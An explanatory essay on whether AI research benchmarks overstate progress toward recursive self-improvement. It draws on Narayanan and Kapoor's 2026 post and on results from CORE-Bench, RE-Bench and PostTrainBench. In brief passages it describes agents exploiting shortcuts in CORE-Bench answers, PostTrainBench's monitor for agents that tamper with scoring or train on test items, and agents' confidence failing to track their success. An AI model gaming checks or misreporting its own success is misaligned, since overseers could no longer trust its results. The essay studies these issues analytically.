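# Do AI research benchmarks overstate progress toward recursive self-improvement? The August 2026 argument from AI as Normal Technology

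## What did the August 2026 post claim?

In August 2026 the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* published a post by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on how to tell whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is close. RSI is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. For example, a model might find a more efficient training method, which its developers use to train a successor that finds a better one. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on some version of this loop. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the usual evidence, scores on tests of AI research, leaves out a large part of what researchers do.

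AI companies treat RSI as a practical goal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the paper that the post presents, cites two examples. In June 2026 Anthropic published the essay "When AI Builds Itself". In July OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model (post-training is the late stage in which developers shape how a model behaves) and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card, which describes its technical details and safety, does not mention this contribution. Helping with one stage of training one smaller model is also well short of the full RSI loop.

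### The terms

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and takes many steps toward a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, for days if necessary. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill out Apple's forms and take the app through review. This cost about $1,000, and a person had to correct one error.

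The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes subagents to which it can delegate work. OpenAI's Codex is a scaffold for OpenAI's own models, while OpenClaw works with models from several companies. The same model may do better in one scaffold than in another, so a result for an agent applies to that combination of model and scaffold.

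A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. MLE-Bench, for instance, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and its scoring program compares an agent's entries with the human leaderboards. Such competitions are *verifiable tasks*, meaning that a program can check success against a measure set in advance, without a person judging the work.

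Once a task has a score, an agent can *hill-climb*, which means making small changes repeatedly and keeping the ones that raise the score. For example, in Autoresearch, a 2026 project by Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, and a short training run after each edit produces a number for how well the model learned. The agent can keep an edit because that number improved, without needing to know why the edit worked.

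In *open-ended research*, the researcher has to come up with the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and judge when to stop. For example, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent how the personas that a language model can take on are structured and how far they can be controlled. No metric measures how good the answer is. The researcher has to choose which traits to study and decide what counts as control. If the first experiment gives disappointing results, the researcher also has to judge whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

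The line between verifiable and open-ended work is less clear than these definitions suggest. Kirgis and colleagues count MLR-Bench, a set of 201 research topics drawn from workshops, as automatically verifiable, although its "verifier" is a language model that grades whole manuscripts against a rubric. Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate on "open-ended" coding sessions, also judged by a language model, as a sign of self-improvement. But a coding request can be vague without being a research question, so people who disagree about whether AI can do open-ended work may mean different kinds of work.

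### The authors and their position

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) identifies Narayanan as a professor and Kapoor as a doctoral candidate at Princeton University. Their newsletter used to be called *AI Snake Oil*, like their 2024 book, and dealt mostly with dubious or harmful present-day uses of AI. They gave it its current name in September 2025, after one of their essays reached a much larger audience than anything they had written before, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

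Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, potentially transformative but not akin to a separate, superintelligent species. They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They do not mean that AI is minor. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated the main argument in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They included the prospects of RSI among the subjects on which society needs better evidence.

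The view that society will change slowly does not logically imply anything about RSI. AI systems might automate AI research quickly while hospitals, courts and schools kept changing at their old speed. The August post is about whether AI capabilities are about to accelerate, and a reader could accept the authors' position on either question while rejecting it on the other.

Kirgis and colleagues devote a section of their paper to possible biases. They acknowledge that some members of the core team are known for thinking RSI is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon, and that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. They recruited coauthors with other expectations and published the disagreements that followed. For later studies, they would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in the core team. These steps don't remove the problem,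 because the core team still chose the questions and ran the experiments, but they give outsiders a fair idea of where to look for bias.

### The post and the paper

The post is titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research" and subtitled "Early evidence from two case studies". Narayanan and Kapoor list it under August 2026 in the newsletter's index, which gives only months. The paper first appeared as a preprint on July 29, 2026, and a revised version is dated August 10. Its 24 authors include researchers at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the University of Toronto, Georgetown and Stanford. The core team is Peter Kirgis, Kapoor, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and Narayanan.

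Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to benchmarks on principle, and their Princeton group released one in September 2024 to test whether agents could reproduce published computational studies from the original code and data. They write that they had wanted to test open-ended research ever since, but waited because they wanted to get the method right.

### The argument in four steps

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by saying that, because the AI community pays so much attention to benchmarks, "they have been the dominant way to evaluate progress towards RSI". The overview of earlier work in Kirgis and colleagues fits this description. Of the fifteen tests and demonstrations it covers, twelve have some kind of automatic scorer and three rely on human reviewers. Those three are AI Scientist-v2 and Zochi, whose papers went through blind peer review, and Agent Laboratory, whose output volunteer researchers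 assessed. Kirgis and colleagues picked the fifteen themselves, so the ratio is only illustrative.

The post acknowledges that, over the previous year, many evaluations had found that agents could make progress where "success is easily verifiable", and that this had prompted "speculation that we are on the verge of RSI". Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the inference from those scores to RSI, not the scores themselves. In a footnote, they predict quick near-term progress wherever a verifiable signal exists. This includes making existing AI systems faster and cheaper to run, which companies already use agents for productively.

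The post's reason is that benchmark tasks differ in kind from much actual research. It says that "while these evaluations are helpful, they are limited to narrow, verifiable tasks", whereas AI research "can be much more open-ended". Researchers often can't tell immediately whether something has succeeded, and they have to test promising hypotheses, backtrack, and consider new or unconventional approaches. The words "can be" leave room for research that consists of little more than raising a score.

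Kirgis and colleagues put the point more bluntly in the paper: "Agents can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses." They extend this to deciding what evidence would settle a question and to recognizing that an approach has failed and starting over is the right move. The claim is close to true by definition when applied to the tasks, because hill-climbing requires a score and these tasks have none. It is less secure as a claim about agents, since a model that has practiced on thousands of scored tasks might pick up some judgment about hypotheses, and only a test can show whether it has.

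In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) identify the same gap in the evidence. They write that existing evidence covers areas including software engineering relevant to AI research, dataset creation and the optimization of defined metrics. The "obvious gap" is the ability to carry a research project from beginning to end. Epoch has no stake in the "normal technology" thesis, so it is harder to attribute the complaint about coverage to Narayanan and Kapoor's general outlook.

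The post therefore concludes that the field needs other measurements alongside benchmarks. It offers the *shadow evaluation*, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. In the first two trials, the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call their method "complementary" to verifiable tests and blind peer review, and say they don't claim it is strictly better than either.

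The first three steps of this argument identify a gap in what benchmarks cover, which is a good reason to build a new test. They don't show how agents would do on that test, and agents might have done well. The "can't yet" in the post's title therefore depends on the two case studies, whose findings Narayanan and Kapoor describe as tentative.

They also leave open whether the missing abilities matter for RSI at all. They call poor performance on open-ended research an "unresolved bottleneck" and say it "remains to be seen" whether it lies on the critical path. They label their own view as opinion: hill-climbing on verifiable tasks can certainly speed up narrow kinds of progress, such as efficiency gains, but they do not think it will lead to "broad RSI or explosive progress". The post offers little to change the mind of a reader who believes that AI companies could get most of the way by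 improving measurable things.

### Limited, or overstated?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the post that benchmarks are limited. This is a weaker claim than saying that benchmarks overstate progress, which the post never does. A score on 75 Kaggle competitions can accurately measure how an agent does on those competitions. It overstates something only when a person reads it as a sign that the agent could run a research program, and the "speculation" in the post is a reading of that sort.

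The stronger word comes from the essay on open-world evaluations. These evaluations test an agent on one or a few long, real-world tasks, and people judge the results mainly by closely reading what the agent did. The essay appeared in the newsletter in April 2026 and as a preprint in May. It introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), the Princeton-led project that later ran the shadow evaluations. In the newsletter version, Kapoor and colleagues write that "benchmarks can both overestimate and underestimate progress". The preprint makes the same point using "overstate" and "understate", and applies it to deployed capability, meaning what AI can do in actual use. Neither version is specifically about AI research.

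Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate progress because developers can optimize a model for anything precise enough to serve as a benchmark. They add that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work, such as unexpected situations and incomplete instructions. They also doubt the *construct validity* of many benchmarks, meaning how well a test measures the ability that people take it to measure.

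Benchmarks can also underestimate what agents can do, a point that gets less attention in the debate over RSI. An agent may fail a web task it could otherwise have done because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks can also spend only a little on each, and it usually reports an average. Finding the most that agents can do requires looking at the best case with generous support. When Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run, the attempt cost about $20,000 and produced one that could compile the Linux kernel. No benchmark could afford hundreds of attempts on that scale. The same test can overestimate in some ways and underestimate in others, so the general argument about benchmarks isn't enough to determine which error is larger for AI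 research.

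## What had AI research benchmarks shown?

Agents' scores on AI research benchmarks rose quickly between 2024 and 2026, and on some tests agents now beat the human results that the designers chose for comparison. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, collected many of these scores in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter *Import AI* whose latest figures date from April 2026. The tests differ in how much they leave to the agent. Some only require it to get another researcher's code to run, while others require it to come up with a method that beats an existing one.

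### Reproducing papers and engineering

CORE-Bench is the Princeton group's 2024 benchmark for reproducing published studies. The agent has to install the right software, run the original code and find the answers to set questions in the output. A program then checks those answers. The best agent at launch used GPT-4o and scored about 21.5% on the hardest set of tasks, according to Clark. In December 2025 one of the benchmark's authors declared it solved, after an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5%. The group has since published a case study of the benchmark's saturation, the point at which scores are too high to tell good agents apart. Researchers do have to reproduce results when they build on other people's work, but the original authors have already decided what to measure and how.

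MLE-Bench, the set of Kaggle competitions, leaves more to the agent, which chooses the model and the training method. The competition's organizers supply the data and the metric. OpenAI released the benchmark in October 2024, and its main score is the share of competitions in which the agent's entry would have earned a medal. Clark gives a first score of 16.9%, for an agent using OpenAI's o1, and a best score of 64.4% as of February 2026, for an agent that combined Gemini 3 with a search over many candidate solutions.

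*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, has the most careful comparison of AI agents with people. The team, most of whom worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 61 machine-learning experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at seven research engineering problems, and ran agents under the same conditions. Each person or agent received a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs (Nvidia chips for training AI models) and a way to check the score while working. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the GPU. Another was to fine-tune GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions. The tasks were hard but feasible. Experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts, and matched or beat the designers' own strong solutions in 24%.

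The winner depended on how much time each side had. The agents, which used the 2024 models o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents benefited from their speed, submitting new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these solutions achieved little, but a few were excellent. Both models produced kernels that beat those of all nine experts who had tried the same task.

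Those models are now two years old, so the experts' lead at 32 hours is out of date. METR also tracks progress through time horizons, which measure how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Clark puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at about 12 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

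Wijk and colleagues call their tasks "open-ended" because nobody prescribes the route to a solution. The tasks are still verifiable in the sense that matters for the August post, since each has a score that the agent can check as it works. Wijk and colleagues note that real research engineering is larger in scope, with less clear objectives and slower feedback.

### Training small models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, a task closer to what AI companies do whenever they release a model. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text and is bad at following instructions, into a usable assistant. Each agent gets a small base model, one target test, a single H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours. It starts without code or training data and may use any method, but it may not train on the test questions, change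 the scoring program or submit a different model. Another language model checks for cheating, and any run it flags gets the original base model's score.

The benchmark uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests. Two tests cover mathematics, at grade-school and competition level. The others cover graduate science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling, in which a model has to produce a correctly formed command for a software tool. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of model and test. The human baseline is the official version of each model, which its developers post-trained.

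In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.5, in the scaffold Claude Code, had ten hours to train Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test in which a model completes Python functions from written descriptions. The agent wrote a to-do list, checked the timer and confirmed which GPU it had. It then tested the untrained model on 20 problems, and the model solved none.

The agent searched the web for a set of coding examples and wrote a program for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It also wrote a filter to remove any example containing any of more than 70 function names from HumanEval, so that it would not accidentally train the model on the test.

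The agent's first training job, two passes through about 203,000 examples, was far too big. After 5 hours and 43 minutes it was 38% done, with nine hours to go, and the command timed out. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and went through them once. Training finished, but the scoring program could not load the model because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needed the file because it also handles images, downloaded it, and measured a score of 28.7% on 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on 30,000 examples, reached 37.3% and submitted the result. The whole run took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in Claude fees.

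The agent recovered well and found an obscure bug without help, but it spent more than half its time on a job that a rough estimate would have ruled out at the start. It could identify its best model from the score, so it never had to decide what "better at coding" should mean.

To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues give each a weight of

1 / (official score − base score)

and rescale the weights so that they add up to one. A test on which the developers themselves gained little therefore counts for more. It follows from this formula that the share of the overall gap an agent closes, between the base models and the official ones, is the plain average of the shares it closes on the seven tests. An agent can therefore make up for a weak result on one test by going past the developers on another.

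Rank and colleagues published the first scores in March 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on a new scaffold for this kind of work, has later ones for the same seven tests:

| What produced the models | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1 | 22% |
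| Base models, untrained but shown a few examples | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer scaffold | 39.0 | 72% |
| The developers' official post-training | 51.1 | 100% |

The fourth row shows that gains in the lower part of the scale can come easily. Putting a few worked examples before the question, with no training, closes about a quarter of the gap. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30 fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer have both passed that level. Rank and colleagues thought that approaching the official score of about 50 would be harder and would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models or even new methods.

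Results also varied widely between tests, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 111% of the gap in function calling and 21% in competition mathematics. Even in the first round of tests, an agent got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was building a general-purpose assistant, while the agent only had to improve the score on one test. Rank and colleagues see such wins as a sign of early ability to automate AI research, "at least for focused hill-climbing".

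The agents also rarely changed their approach. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, as a second stage. From one attempt to the next, agents mostly adjusted the data and the settings. *TrainExplorer* presents a scaffold, the software around the model, that is meant to reduce this habit. The agent draws up alternative strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, and the scaffold changes one component at a time so that the agent can tell what helped. With the same model, GLM-5.2, the score rose from 31.7 in Claude Code to 39.0 in the new scaffold, and the rate at which the agent switched strategy rose from 9.5% to 37.5%. So a better scaffold reduced some of what looked like a lack of judgment in the model, at least where a score could confirm that the switch had helped.

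The gap has narrowed further on version 1.2 of the benchmark, which has no function-calling test. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for one base model, Qwen3-4B. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 53.7, compared with 15.5 for the untrained model and 61.2 for the official version, so it closes about 83% of the gap between them. It beat the official version in writing, health advice and coding, but got only 25% in competition mathematics, compared with the official version's 53%. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because the tests and weights have changed and the other three base models are missing. The scaffold affects scores here too. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.9 in Claude Code and 50.2 in another scaffold, Locus.

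*MMPostTrainBench* (2026), published in October, makes the same kind of task larger and harder. Agents have eight GPUs and up to 24 hours to improve a 30-billion-parameter model that works with images, audio and video as well as text. The model's developers have already post-trained it, so there should be less to gain from just teaching it to follow instructions.

### Improving methods

Kirgis and colleagues consider MLS-Bench, from May 2026, the closest of these benchmarks to their own test of open-ended research. An agent must devise and code an improvement to a known machine-learning system or algorithm, changing only a narrow part of the program. The scoring program compares the result with what human experts achieved. AIRS-Bench, from earlier in 2026, has 20 tasks that cover the whole research cycle. The agent gets no baseline code and is scored on data it has not seen.

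ResearchGym uses five recent papers but hides the method that each introduced. The agent gets the data, the earlier methods and the test code, and has to find its own way to do better. An agent using GPT-5 managed this in only one of 15 runs, with an improvement of 11.5%, as gentic.news reported in *ResearchGym Exposes AI's 'Capability-Reliability Gap' in Scientific Discovery*. On average, it completed 26.5% of the subtasks.

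GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. The result also comes from a single agent on five papers. It fits a pattern in which agents do worse as tasks leave more of the thinking to them, but I would not put much weight on it without newer scores.

"Narrow" only partly describes the tasks in ResearchGym and MLS-Bench. To do well on either, an agent has to think of a method, and thinking of methods is a large part of research. But the agent doesn't have to find the question, choose the data or decide what would count as an answer.

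### Automated improvement runs

Several groups have also let agents work on a single measurable goal for a long time to see how far they could get. Anthropic has asked each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor as much as possible. Anthropic chose both the program and the measure. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times over the original code in May 2025, Opus 4.5 achieved 16.5 times in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

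For Autoresearch, released in March 2026, Karpathy fixed the objective in advance as a lower training loss (the small model's prediction error) or better efficiency. In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect ran a much larger search on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest whose rules set the objective of training a model to about GPT-2's level in the shortest time. Its agents tried many training configurations, and the company reported that they had beaten its human baseline. Rank and colleagues recount that on an earlier benchmark based on the same contest, the best agents in 2025 recovered only 46% of the speedup that people had achieved, even with hints. The two set-ups differ, so the results give only a rough sense of the change.

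Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, worked on an AI safety problem that people may one day face, which is how to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a version of this problem by using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Several agents worked in parallel on better ways to do this, and their score depended on how well the strong model then performed. They beat Anthropic's human baseline. Clark notes that a person first gave the agents a research direction, that the experiment was fairly small, and that the result did not yet carry over to a production model.

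AIDE2, which the company Weco published in July 2026, is the most self-referential of these projects. Its agents improve the tools and instructions of a system that runs automated experiments. An outer loop tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps those that score better. Kirgis and colleagues count AIDE2, the NanoGPT runs, and the weak-to-strong runs among the cases in which agents beat expert human performance, each time on a fixed, narrow metric.

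### From scores to forecasts

Clark used results like these to argue that AI research and development with no human involvement was likely ("60%+") by the end of 2028. By this he meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a model well behind the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

Clark starts with coding. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview, while time horizons grew from seconds to hours. He then cites steep rises on CORE-Bench, MLE-Bench and Anthropic's training task. He also cites PostTrainBench and work on GPU kernels, although he says progress on kernels is hard to track over time because no benchmark for it is especially popular. He adds that agents can now manage other agents,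 which lets them divide up larger projects. He admits that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them.

To extend his argument from engineering to research, Clark relies on the view that AI mostly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. In his view, ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If that is right, AI systems could improve themselves without much creativity, though more slowly than if they had new ideas. He writes that AI can automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering", but that it is "not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate".

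The benchmarks support the engineering part of this argument well. They offer much less support for the claim that research is mostly engineering, which comes from Clark's reading of the field's history. The overall trend he cites doesn't strengthen that claim, because in nearly all the tests he combines, someone has already chosen the goal and the way to score it. Adding more such tests makes it more certain that agents are good at these tasks, but doesn't show how they perform on tasks without a preset goal and scoring method.

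Clark's summary of PostTrainBench also made the agents' scores sound better than they were. He wrote that agents achieved about half the improvement that human developers did, citing scores of 25 to 28 against 51. But the base models started at 7.5, so the agents had closed 40% to 47% of the gap between the base models and the human developers. Adding a few examples to the prompt would have closed 24%. The trend Clark described did continue, and by November agents had closed about two-thirds of the gap on the same seven tests.

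Weco titled its July post on AIDE2 "The first evidence of recursive self-improvement". There is a reasonable case for the phrase, because automated experiments improved a system for running experiments. But the work changed only the scaffold's tools and instructions, so it falls short of the full RSI loop, in which the models themselves improve.

The word "first" is also hard to defend. Kirgis and colleagues list earlier projects of the same kind, including STOP, from 2024, in which a language model improved the scaffolding code it was running in. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrote their own code, and the system kept the versions that scored well on coding benchmarks. Rank and colleagues credited that system with "recursive self-improvement in coding agents" in March, four months before Weco's post.

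Researchers who work on post-training make the connection more cautiously. Zheng and colleagues trained the model GLM-5.3 on 350 records of model-training experiments, which raised its score on version 1.2 of PostTrainBench from 36.6 to 48.2. They present this as a path toward systems that sustain their own progress. This comes closer to the full loop than changing a scaffold does, because the model itself got better at running experiments. However, GLM-5.3 then used this skill to train Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model that could not have replaced it. The researchers also assembled the training records and chose the tests, so people still directed the parts of the loop that PostTrainBench does not score.

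## Why might a benchmark overstate progress?

Narayanan and Kapoor give some of their reasons for distrusting benchmark scores as a guide to research ability in the August post, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and others in the essay on open-world evaluations by Kapoor and colleagues. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A task can serve as a benchmark only if someone specifies it exactly and supplies an automatic grader.
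2. Whoever does this has to choose the question, the measure of success and the point at which the work is finished.
3. Those choices make up much of open-ended research.
4. So a benchmark score leaves much of open-ended research untested.
5. Developers can train a model on anything that a program can grade.
6. So the skills that benchmarks test will tend to improve faster than the skills they leave out.
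7. Anyone who reads rising scores as an equal rise in research ability will therefore overestimate progress.

Steps 1 to 4 concern what benchmarks cover, and they would hold even if no developer had trained a model on anything like a benchmark. The claim that scores exaggerate progress also depends on steps 5 and 6, because a test of coding alone would still track overall progress well if agents' judgment were improving as fast as their coding.

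The reason for step 5 is that benchmarks have the exact tasks and automatic scores that reinforcement learning requires. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, also support this kind of training, so developers could train directly on benchmark tasks. Keeping some test questions secret gives limited protection because the public training tasks may closely resemble them.

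A milder version of the problem can occur without training. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers who test an agent on a fixed benchmark see where it fails and adjust its prompts, tools and time limits. Some of those adjustments help only on that benchmark.

None of this is cheating, and a model that practices on thousands of coding tasks does get better at coding. But people can draw the wrong conclusion from its score, which is a problem of construct validity. An agent may score well by finding a shortcut, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Or it may have exactly the ability the tasks require, while the benchmark's name or publicity suggests a broader one. Step 4 is about this second mismatch, which better answer keys would not fix.

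Step 1 is weaker than it used to be because benchmarks such as MLR-Bench use a language model for grading, though someone still has to write the criteria.

### What the agent has to decide

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides research into seven stages, from surveying earlier work to writing up. The table below adds choosing a question, choosing a measure and deciding to stop. It compares two benchmarks that leave very different amounts of this work to the agent.

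| Stage of a project | CORE-Bench | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Original authors | Benchmark's designers |
| Surveying earlier work | Original authors | Agent, if it wants to |
| Choosing an approach | Original authors | Agent |
| Deciding what counts as success | Original authors and designers | Designers |
| Finding data | Original authors | Agent |
| Setting up the software | Agent | Agent |
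| Writing the code | Original authors, with repairs by the agent | Agent |
| Running the experiments | Agent | Agent |
| Analyzing the results | Agent looks up the answer to a set question | Agent compares scores |
| Deciding when to stop | The task ends with the answer | Agent, within ten hours |
| Writing up | Not required | Not required |

PostTrainBench leaves most of the stages to the agent, but its fixed measure of success makes those stages easier. An agent that picks a poor approach finds out from the score within an hour or two and can try another. Without a score, it would have to work out for itself what had gone wrong.

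RE-Bench's designers associate real research engineering with unclear goals and slow feedback. These conditions would also reduce the agents' main advantage on the benchmark, which is speed. Submitting many solutions quickly helps a lot when each one gets a score right away, but much less when a result takes a week.

Lin and colleagues tested how agents handle research that is already under way. They collected the working sessions of researchers who had used agents on their own projects and cut each session off at a request the researcher had actually made. A new agent then received the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still applied, and the project's files as they stood, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. The benchmark has 75 tasks and 1,173 yes-or-no checks, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every check for that task. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 66.2% of the tasks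 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%. The other five models each passed less than 40%.

One task was to repair a crashed training run. In two attempts, the agent got training running again and the model's parameters updated correctly. But in one of them, the agent also changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated its errors, which contradicted the paper the project was based on. That attempt failed four of the 20 checks. A grader that checked only whether training had resumed would have passed both attempts.

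Three of the models each passed about 69% of the tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice. When the checks also covered earlier decisions and the existing files, the pass rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Some fall was inevitable, because extra requirements can only lower an all-or-nothing pass rate. The change in the gap between the models is more informative, because they looked nearly identical under the narrower checks but the best and worst were more than 11 points apart under the full set.

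The results by stage only partly fit the argument. Design was among the three hardest stages for every model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but so was execution, which agents are supposed to do well. ARE-bench also shows that a benchmark with an automatic judge can include some of the messiness that other benchmarks leave out. It still leaves out the choice of a research question, since every task starts from a researcher's specific request.

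### An invented example

Suppose that an agent carries out experiments successfully 90% of the time, picks a workable hypothesis 30% of the time and judges the evidence correctly 40% of the time. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the last two. If a project needs all three, the agent completes

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.108

or about 11% of projects. A benchmark that supplies the hypothesis and the measure of success tests only execution, so it gives the agent 90%.

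The next table adds an earlier agent that was worse at execution and a later one that is better at choosing hypotheses.

| | Execution (benchmark score) | Workable hypothesis | Judging evidence | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | 60% | 30% | 40% | 7.2% |
| Current agent | 90% | 30% | 40% | 10.8% |
| Later agent | 90% | 60% | 40% | 21.6% |

Between the first two agents, the benchmark score rises by 30 points, while success on whole projects rises by less than four. Both increase by half, though, so the benchmark misleads only people who read its 30 points as 30 points of research ability. Between the second and third agents, success on whole projects doubles while the benchmark score stays the same. A benchmark with poor coverage can miss progress as well as exaggerate it, depending on which skills are improving.

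The calculation assumes that the agent must succeed at every stage and that its success at one stage is independent of its success at the others. Neither assumption is very realistic. If a person supplied the hypothesis, the agent would complete 36% of projects. If the agent tended to succeed at all three stages on the same projects, it could complete up to 30%, its lowest success rate at any stage. If its failures at different stages fell on different projects, it might complete none.

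It also assumes a single attempt. If an agent tried five independent hypotheses, there would be an 83% chance that at least one was workable, which would raise success on whole projects to about 30%. But the agent would then have to recognize the one good result among five, which may be harder than judging one result. Agents are fast and cheap enough to make many attempts, so poor judgment of evidence could limit them more than poor hypotheses do.

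### A benchmark that agents have solved

Agents have nearly solved CORE-Bench, which makes it a good benchmark for checking what a high score means. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to search the records of agents' runs for suspicious successes and failures, then inspected the flagged cases themselves. Of the 45 tasks at the hardest level, 20 had shortcuts and 15 had errors, with four tasks in both groups.

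The shortcuts inflated scores. In one task, agents had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, and they could guess it from the order in which a popular plotting program assigns colors, without running the study's code. Many of the errors lowered scores instead. In one task, agents had to give the highest value on an axis, but the answer key contained the lowest. These faults were hard to notice until agents improved, because earlier agents had rarely got far enough to find a shortcut or to give a correct answer that didn't match the key.

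Scores stayed high after Nadgir and colleagues removed the shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts were not the main reason for the high scores. The team removed or repaired 31 tasks and added ten, which left 39. The best agent then scored 100%, and the next four each missed one task. The team also wrote 19 separate tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, which the original benchmark had barely covered or left out. The five best agents scored between 89% and 100% on those.

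*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scores that bunch at the top because models have mastered the task from scores that bunch because the test can no longer tell models apart. CORE-Bench accuracy no longer separates the leading agents, but the corrected results also suggest mastery. A small randomized experiment by Nadgir and colleagues supports this. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long, and in 19 of the 25 sessions with it, the agent needed no help after the initial setup. The five researchers coauthored the study and knew when they were using an agent, and the experiment measured time rather than correctness, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

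Agents that scored high on this benchmark could do the job, in new fields as well as the original ones. This work, which Narayanan and Kapoor coauthored with others, is evidence against any general claim that benchmarks mislead. It isn't evidence against step 4, because the tasks from new fields were still reproduction tasks.

In the same study, Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents after each task how confident they were in their answers. The agents had succeeded 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%, and it was no better than guessing at separating successes from failures. Their confidence tracked the number of error messages they had encountered, which was unrelated to whether the answer was right. An accuracy score doesn't measure this weakness, but it would matter a good deal in a project without an answer key, where the agent would rely on its own judgment to decide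 what to do next.

### Code that passes tests

Clark begins his case with SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that counts a software fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. The usual standard for such work is human review. In an open-source project, the people who maintain the code read each proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to accept it.

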